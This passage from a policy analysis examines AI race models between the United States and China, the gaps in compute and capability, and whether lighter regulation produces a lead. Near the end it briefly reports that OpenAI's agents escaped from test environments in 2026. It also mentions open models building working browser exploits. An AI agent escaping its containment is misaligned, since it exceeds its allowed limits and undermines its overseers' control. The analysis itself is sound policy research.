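The warning about information depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied races in which a small advantage only improves a state's chances of winning, and found that races are usually more dangerous when small advantages matter more. In a 2022 draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they explain that rivals cut corners when they learn that they are level,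 but compete less when they learn that they are far apart. The second effect is often stronger unless a tiny lead almost guarantees victory.

Judged by the 2013 model alone, proposals for Washington and Beijing to exchange test results could be harmful. But the later version seems closer to the real competition, because a lead in AI depends on chips, talent and luck as well as on precautions.

### A legal minimum for one state

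The 2013 paper's model can illustrate what happens when one state regulates and another does not, although the paper does not discuss laws. Suppose each team is a state's AI industry, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and a law sets the lowest safety level a team may choose. The outcomes below are approximate because the winner has to stay slightly under the level at which it would tie.

| Legal minimum | Outcome with e = 1 | Outcome with e = 0.4 |
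|---|---|---|
| None | Leader wins at 0.2 | Leader wins at 0.5 |
| 0.3 for the leader only | Follower wins at 0.1 | Leader wins at 0.5 |
| 0.6 for the leader only | Follower wins at 0.4 | Follower wins at 0.4 |
| 0.5 for the follower only | Leader wins at 0.7 | Leader wins at 0.7 |
| 0.5 for both | Leader wins at 0.7 | Leader wins at 0.7 |

With e = 1, imposing a minimum safety level of 0.6 on the leader alone makes the race safer by raising the winner's safety level from 0.2 to 0.4. But the follower now wins, which the leading state considers as bad as a disaster, so it would have no selfish reason to pass the law.

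A law that binds only the leader can also increase the danger. When e = 1, a minimum safety level of 0.3 is enough to make the leader lose the race, and the follower wins with a safety level of 0.1. When e = 0.4, a minimum of 0.6 lowers the winner's safety level from 0.5 to 0.4.

A minimum safety level for the follower works better. If the follower can't go below 0.5, the leader can raise its own safety to almost 0.7 and still win. A shared minimum of 0.5 has the same result, because the leader already exceeds it. With e = 0.4, the follower also benefits from its own law. It loses either way, but a disaster is less likely, so its expected payoff rises from 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 to 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. But the leader will keep its precautions low unless it believes the follower will obey the law.

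American developers lead Chinese ones by some months, so in this illustration a Chinese minimum would improve safety more than an American one. Neither country has a rule that closely resembles the minimum in the model. The American state laws mostly require a company to follow its own safety framework. China's filing tests slow developers down, but their main purpose is to control political content, so they lower a developer's score without raising s. If they lowered a Chinese follower's score by 0.1, the American lead would grow to 0.3, and with e = 1 the American leader could raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.3. The same content rules in the leading country would shrink the lead and make the race more dangerous.

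The duties the EU imposes on developers of general-purpose models come closer to a shared minimum standard because they apply to both American and Chinese developers, though only for models on the European market.

### Limits on the leader in a simulated race

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a more detailed simulation, also suggests that the design of a limit matters. It models a leading country and a follower as they progress from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower starts six months behind and takes fewer precautions. The paper's percentages describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real danger.

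If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent. Some limits on the leader lower this figure and others raise it:

| What the leader does while the follower races | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% |
| Keeps its monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% |
| Moves computing power from customers to safety research | 57% |
| Pauses for 12 months but continues safety research | 29% |

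Without a rival, the ceiling would lower the leader's own risk from 75 to 65 per cent. But it slows the leader late in the race, when models are most dangerous, and lets the follower nearly catch up without taking the same care. Moving computing power away from customers doesn't slow the leader's research.

A pause by the leader alone does almost as well as a 12-month pause by both countries, which gives 27 per cent. The follower takes 12 months to close a six-month gap because it gets 81 per cent of its initial progress by learning from the leader's advances, and it has less and less to learn once the leader stops.

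These results depend on the assumption that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other. If the follower keeps going until it finishes too, the leader's 12-month pause leaves a 94 per cent chance of catastrophe. A government that wants to restrain its own developers would therefore have to worry about what the other country does after losing.

Gan also asks how long a mutual pause could last. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats later would catch up faster, and the other side needs more monitoring to deter it. In the main example, an agreement remains worthwhile for almost 19 months, or almost 32 if monitoring costs half as much. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could close the six-month gap in 4.4 months, and no agreement would hold at the original monitoring cost.

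### When a pause serves both states

Critics of a pause often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches this result by assuming that each state values its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. This assumption leaves out the risk of disaster, so it guarantees that racing is each state's best choice, even if ruin were certain.

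*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes the cost of catastrophe in its model. Two states choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly all economically relevant work. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The model expresses the cost of catastrophe as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely.

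The next table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all race. In the last column, one state has a lead that would give it an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states made the same choice.

| Cost of catastrophe | States are level | One state leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause if they trust each other; otherwise both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
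| 5 | Both pause if they trust each other; otherwise both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

When the states are evenly matched, each prefers to pause if the other does, provided the cost is above about 1.6. If the other keeps racing, each would pause only at a cost above about 8.9. Between those figures, each state needs to trust that the other will pause too, and talks and inspections could help build that trust. Cutting the winner's advantage by 30 per cent also helps, because it lowers the first threshold from 1.6 to 0.8.

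The second row shows why a strict leader might face a lenient follower. The leader will probably win even if it pauses, so it has little reason to risk a catastrophe. If the follower races while the leader pauses, the follower's chance of winning rises from about 12 to about 38 per cent, which is enough for it to accept the risk at a cost of 2.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, and cite expert letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes. Two of the researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until people can build it safely. Much of their evidence also comes from the United States and Britain, so it is weak evidence of how harmful Beijing thinks loss of control would be. China's official warnings suggest that Beijing expects some harm, but they don't show whether that harm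 is above or below a threshold.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) get a similar result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models a race with no finish line. Two firms can change speed at any time, while knowledge about safety advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, and would end both firms' profits. The outcome depends on three numbers: g, the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed; α, how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit; and β, how fast its rival's progress lowers it.

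If the effective risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start level can't keep to a safe pace permanently. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing in all circumstances is no longer stable. Between these thresholds, either racing or restraint can last. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety progress lowers both thresholds, so safety research makes restraint easier to sustain and also makes AI safer.

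Hidden progress has the opposite effect in the middle range, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but in their model the teams choose only once. When rivals can respond to each other over time, information allows each to make its restraint conditional on the other's. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

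### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader could also offer the follower something for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the follower gives up one dangerous line of research and the leader shares other discoveries. The paper compares this to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounce nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear energy. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so, partly because of the treaty and partly because of alliances and other factors.

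Payments work less well than shared technology because a leader that got far enough ahead would have no reason to keep paying, and the follower would expect this from the start. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the deal. The bargain can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

When early AI advances are valuable and the final prize is large, a deal requires a follower close enough to make the leader want one, but not so close that it prefers to race. Chinese progress could therefore help or hurt the chances of an agreement, depending on what the United States is willing to offer. In the 2013 model and in Gan's, by contrast, a narrower gap only makes restraint harder.

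The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and China has proposed export controls of its own, so both governments are moving away from this bargain. Stafford and Trager also do not say how negotiators would measure a fair amount of shared research. A treaty would need such a measure, which would have to separate useful discoveries from those that help a follower build the system it has promised not to build.

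### Sprints and marathons

In evolutionary models, successful strategies spread through a population and the rest disappear, so the models don't need to assume that players calculate their best move. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers must complete a number of steps to reach AI supremacy in some field. Safe developers take precautions that reduce their payoff, and they move at speed 1. Unsafe developers skip the precautions and move faster, but risk a disaster that harms only themselves. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that customers discover an unsafe developer's behaviour and refuse its products.

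The length of the race was especially important. The modellers explained in The Conversation that in short races, or "sprints", developers who ignored safety always won, so regulation made sense. In long races, or "marathons", careless developers did not always win, and regulation could hold back useful work. The modellers concluded that a single rule for every kind of AI would be a mistake.

This gives some support to China's practice of regulating field by field, though not to its choice of fields. It would also favour regulating the most capable models first if developers expect a decisive breakthrough soon. But nobody knows how long the race will last, and a regulator who expects a long race may act too late if it turns out to be short. The assumption that disasters harm only the careless developer also fits a faulty product much better than an AI system that escapes human control.

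Researchers have begun to study such races in experiments with people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led players to make unsafe choices. If governments behave in the same way, a policy that pushes a rival further behind could make it more reckless. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, however, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, avoids a risky technology until it has caught up.

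### Companies inside the race

Firms, rather than states, train most frontier models. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same resources are spread over more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, and the danger rises.

Once their number passes a critical point, firms keep racing even though each expects reaching artificial general intelligence to do it more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. A company that warns about AI and builds it anyway could be following this logic, and so could a state.

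In the model, extra resources always speed up development. They increase danger when many firms are racing, but can reduce it when there are few, because they leave more money for safety. This supports a concern that people in China raised about American chip controls, that laboratories short of computing power may neglect safety. It doesn't show that the controls have had this effect, since the model doesn't include national borders or a government trying to keep a military advantage.

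Firms in this model can also gain from a credible promise to go slowly, because their rivals then slow down too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a common rule. In the paper's scenario, three competing laboratories have a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 6 per cent under a common limit on research speed. Requiring each laboratory to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, up from 5 per cent, lowers the risk only to 54 per cent, because the laboratories then race faster.

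A government can impose a common rule on its own companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that this is much harder between countries, because no regulator has authority over them.

### Objections to race models

Many race models end when somebody wins. Stafford and Trager criticize such fixed endpoints because real competitions have no known length and rivals respond to each other. The Conversation article describes hundreds of AI races with different goals. A government that mainly wants AI in its factories, as China's targets suggest, can come second and still get most of what it wants. In the 2013 model, this would mean a low value of e and a safer race. If Beijing sees the frontier as a contest for military dominance, e could be close to 1. Nobody has measured e, and Washington may assume a higher value than Chinese leaders would give.

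Each state also contains many players. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that politicians play their own games inside each country, and that a four-year election cycle can reward decisions that hurt the nation later. China has no such elections, but the CAC and the NDRC have different mandates, provinces compete for computing centres, and Z.ai decided by itself to delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights. A model with one value of e for China has to average over all these actors, so it would miss a case in which the leadership wanted restraint and a local government helped a company avoid it.

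The trade-off between safety and speed is an assumption. A company that learns to make agents follow instructions gets a product that is both safer and more useful. For instance, Z.ai's customers benefit when GLM-5.2 resists hijacking. Emery and colleagues mention earlier work in which safety and research progress support each other. Weakening the trade-off has a large effect in the 2013 model. If each unit of safety lowers the score by only half a unit, a leader with Δ = 0.2 and e = 1 can choose a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. If safety does not lower the score at all, the leader can choose 1. But the precautions that governments argue about, such as holding back a finished model until testers have examined it, will always take time.

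The models also differ in who suffers from a disaster and who can cause one. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that in the 2013 model, every team gets a payoff of zero after a disaster, so all are hurt equally. Only the winner can cause a disaster in that model. Emery and colleagues let the loser's system do harm as well, and find that this makes the race more dangerous. Losers tend to be weaker teams that cut more corners, and each team is tempted to rely on the other's precautions.

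None of these models includes payoffs for countries that aren't racing. A disaster would harm people in Vietnam or Brazil too, so a risk that both racers find worth taking could still be a very bad one for the world.

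## Whether lighter rules produce a lead

Formal race models assume that precautions slow a state down. How much rules slow developers in practice is an empirical question, and the best-measured effects are those of privacy law and chip export controls rather than those of limits on frontier risk.

### The argument and its critics

In its strongest form, the case against regulation has four parts:

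1. Strict rules slow the developers who must follow them.
2. The American lead over China is short enough for that delay to matter.
3. Chinese developers face no comparable brake.
4. If a less careful rival takes the lead, its models set the level of danger for everyone, and the strict country has given up influence without becoming safer.

Under this argument, even a sensible safety rule could make the world more dangerous if it put a careless developer in the lead.

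President Trump and Senator Cruz have both made similar arguments. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. A month later, OpenAI applied the argument to copyright, telling the White House that the race would effectively be over if only Chinese developers could train freely on copyrighted works. OpenAI has since supported Illinois's audit law, so it does not apply the argument to every rule.

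Sheehan rejects the claim that China does not restrain AI development, because Chinese companies largely caught up under the world's heaviest AI rules. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, takes the danger of losing the lead seriously but argues that the United States has enough computing power to slow down and still stay ahead.

How much a rule reduces a country's lead depends largely on whether it delays releases or research. Suppose the American lead is three months. A rule that holds back every finished model for one month cuts the lead in released models to two months but doesn't shrink it further. A rule that slows research by 10 per cent sets American developers back 1.2 months every year. If Chinese developers kept up their speed, the whole lead would be gone in two and a half years.

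### How far behind Chinese models are

Capability lag is how long one country's best models take to match another's on the same tests. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single index. On that index, American developers have built every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14.

Most newer estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a fair substitute for comparing countries, since the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones American, but it leaves out closed Chinese models such as ByteDance's.

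*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the newest Claude model scored 368.

The lag depends on the measurement date. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Counted from then, the lag was about 52 days.

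Chinese models are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, scores about the same as the best closed models did half a year earlier. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 tests and finds that open models lag much further on the tests with private questions than on the others.

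| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, general tests | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, general tests | 4 months on average |
| Barry, October 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, public tests | 4–6 months |
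| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, private tests | 8–10 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general tests | 7 months on average |

Developers can train for public tests, sometimes by accident when the questions end up in the training data. The longer lags on private tests are therefore probably closer to what a customer with an unusual problem would notice. All these figures leave out models that laboratories use only internally. If American companies wait longer than Chinese companies to release their best models, the true gap is wider than the table shows.

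The lead is short enough to make the argument's second claim plausible, because a rule that delayed American research by six months could matter a great deal. But a one-month test before release would not put China ahead on any of these estimates.

### Chips, money and people

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In November 2023 it extended the licence requirement to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operate. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, had to repeat this point in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS had loosened its licensing policy for some chips in January, but Beijing then resisted buying them.

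The resulting gap is large. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. Parrack puts the American advantage at about nine to one. The estimate of 5 per cent by DeepSeek's founder implied twenty to one.

Chinese chips can't close the gap soon. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total computing power, because it makes fewer chips and each is less powerful. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied satellite images of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. They used the size and number of its cooling units to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and from that how many chips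 they held. Their estimate was the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of China's largest AI data centres, but it has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Chinese developers have had more computing power than these figures suggest, because they also used smuggled chips and rented chips abroad. Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. According to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that reached China total more than 1.5 gigawatts, five times the power capacity of the AI buildings at Horinger.

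Renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres was legal for Chinese companies until recently. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) summarizes reporting by The Information that Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips this way, and that the access was vital for training Kimi K3. On 16 November 2026 the Trump administration restricted such rentals. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that foreign data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify their end users, and that chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing. Moonshot has dropped a planned $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia.

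Money and talent are hard to separate from chips. American companies attract many times more private investment than Chinese ones. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), writes that their higher revenue pays for engineers, including many from China who also come for the computing power. The Asia Society found that chatbots and other text services earn little inside China, so Chinese laboratories increasingly depend on customers abroad. A laboratory without enough chips to serve those customers earns less to spend on researchers and the next model.

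#### What Chinese developers complain about

Chinese developers name chips as their main problem. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, Chinese participants told the Asia Society that their main grievances were export controls and American blacklists of Chinese companies. Developers there also found China's own rules burdensome, but these were not a main grievance.

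Chinese executives can criticize Washington more safely than they can criticize the CAC, so such conversations may understate the burden of domestic rules. But Moonshot's willingness to pay $150 million for rented chips supports the complaint. China's filing rules also explain the lag poorly, because they do not stop a company from training a model or selling it only abroad, and the lag estimates date a model from its release in any country. The rules could still slow development indirectly by taking up engineers' time and limiting what goes into the training data.

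#### Why the gap is not wider

Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. If so, a rule would have to cut American research speed by 47 per cent to bring the two level.

But the gap has not grown by more than five months a year, as it would have if American laboratories had worked 1.9 times as fast and their rivals had learned nothing from them. Chinese developers keep up partly by learning from American models, through published research and through distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. Slower American progress would therefore also slow China down, though perhaps by less.

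This help is shrinking too. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that DeepSeek put its lag at three to six months. Parekh writes that by October its researchers thought the gap could widen to nine months if American companies stopped distillation completely. Anthropic and OpenAI have policed distillation much more aggressively since September.

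If the lag grows over the coming year while China's AI rules stay roughly the same, access to American technology must matter more than regulation. It will be harder to separate the effect of chips from that of distillation, because Washington and the companies acted within weeks of each other.

### What rules have delayed

The best-known delays have been in Europe. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after questions from Ireland's privacy regulator. Apple brought its AI features to American iPhones in October 2024 and to European ones the following spring, and blamed EU competition law for the delay. Meta launched its assistant in the EU in March 2025, nine months after the Irish regulator had asked it to pause training on Europeans' posts. Meta's licences for some open models that handle images also exclude users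 based in the EU.

All of these delays began before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. They came from privacy and competition law, and the companies were lobbying against some of the rules they blamed. The delays made Europeans wait for products but did not stop Google or Meta from training their next models.

Economists have measured larger effects from the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, which took effect in 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law and that the launch of new apps fell by half. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer and colleagues, 2024) found that the law led European companies to store 26 per cent less data than similar American ones. Some of that reduction was intended, but strict rules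 can clearly leave a region with fewer products, and rules for social protection may have a larger effect than limits aimed at a handful of frontier developers.

Estimates of the AI Act's own compliance costs are mainly forecasts. In 2021 the European Commission expected complying with the Act to cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, a total of between 5 and 9 per cent of the system's value. The Commission was promoting the law and had reason to choose low assumptions. Because the high-risk rules have been delayed, nobody can yet check the forecast against actual costs.

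China's approval process caused a delay about as long as the European ones. Baidu showed Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, five and a half months later. DeepSeek released its R1 model less than 17 months after that, under the same rules.

The United States imposed the most abrupt restriction in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable 5 models. Anthropic responded by suspending access for everyone. Gordon reports that shares in Z.ai rose more than 30 per cent on the next trading day, after the company released GLM-5.2 and advertised open models as a dependable alternative.

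This is the best recent example of a Chinese competitor benefiting from a limit on an American model. But Anthropic was selling a newer Fable model to the public by September, and American models kept the lead.

Weak safety measures can also slow a developer down. Parrack lists failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release that together delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, after its agents had escaped from test environments. A slower pace might have prevented some of these setbacks. It is less clear that existing law would have, because California's SB 53 was already in force when they happened.

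### Moving to escape a rule

A company gains little by moving if the law applies based on where it sells its product. A laboratory that left Paris for Dubai would still have to follow EU rules unless it gave up its European customers.

A limit on equipment is easier to escape, because it depends on where the equipment is and who controls it. The clearest case of AI work moving to a more permissive place is Chinese developers renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia because they couldn't legally import them. They were avoiding an American trade restriction, not a safety rule. AIAIAI.FYI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the November rule has already delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business. Some of that work may move back to China, where foreign inspectors would have even less access to it.

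New data centres follow chips, electricity and customers as well as law, and in the Gulf the supply of chips depends on American licences.

### Strict markets and Chinese models

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of European rules through the market the "Brussels effect". If changing a product for one large market is expensive, a company may apply the strictest market's rules everywhere. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models in August 2025. Foreign legislators also copy the EU's legal texts, as Vietnam and Kazakhstan did.

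The effect is weaker when a company can make a separate version or stay away. Meta refused to sign the code, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories, even though Europeans use Chinese models.

Chinese models are popular mainly because they are cheap and open. In June 2026, the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform where developers choose among many models, all came from Chinese companies. Gordon gives DeepSeek V4 Pro's price as $3.48 per million output tokens (pieces of text), compared with $50 for Fable 5. OpenRouter attracts customers who shop around, and large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the ranking overstates the Chinese share of the whole market.

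*China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, in Scientific American, points out that publishing Kimi K3 could spread it far beyond Moonshot's infrastructure. For example, a German company can run the model on its own Nvidia hardware without giving any Chinese company remote access.

Countries with strict rules have found it easier to restrict Chinese apps than Chinese models. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but the model's weights remained available for download. The EU can regulate a company that builds a service on those weights, and the AI Act requires the original developer of a systemic-risk model to appoint a representative in the EU. However, a fine is harder to collect from a developer with no office or revenue in Europe.

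Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. This lends some support to the claim that restraint in one country is futile, because a country that restricted only its own developers would still face attackers using that model. But closed models had reached the same general level of hacking ability six or seven months earlier. Holding those models back for a time, as Anthropic did with Mythos, can give defenders months to repair software before anyone can download a similar model.

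### Why comparing countries misleads

The United States has few federal AI rules and leads in AI. China requires approval before a public launch and follows closely. The EU has the broadest AI law and trails both. The three differ in almost everything, so their ranking can't settle whether light rules produce a lead. It also can't settle whether prior approval is better than the European method, even though China is ahead of the EU.

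The timing also does not fit a simple legal explanation, because American developers were already ahead in 2023, before any of the three American state laws or the AI Act existed. Duties that began in 2025 cannot have caused Europe's shortage of frontier developers, though older privacy law, scarcer venture capital and a divided market may all have contributed.

Light rules alone are not enough to produce a lead. Japan, India and Singapore regulate AI lightly, and none of them has a developer at the frontier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are based in California, which has had one of America's strictest AI laws since January 2026. They settled there long before the law, so their presence does not show that strict rules attract AI companies.

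American companies have fallen behind in open-weight models even though no American law bans the release of weights. In 2023 Meta's Llama 2 was the first open model to approach the frontier, according to SemiAnalysis. By December 2026 the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on Raschka's measure, almost twice as far as China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Most of the strongest American developers could earn more by keeping their models closed.

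Governments also choose rules partly based on their country's position in the AI industry, and strict limits on frontier models do the least economic harm in countries where nobody builds them. Strict laws would therefore be correlated with weak AI industries even if the laws had no effect on development.

Following the same developer through a change in the law would provide better evidence. For example, Illinois's audit duty begins in 2028, and researchers could compare how long the largest developers take to release a finished model before and after that date. They would also need to measure the speed of research inside the companies, which matters more to the length of the lead and can't be inferred from release dates.
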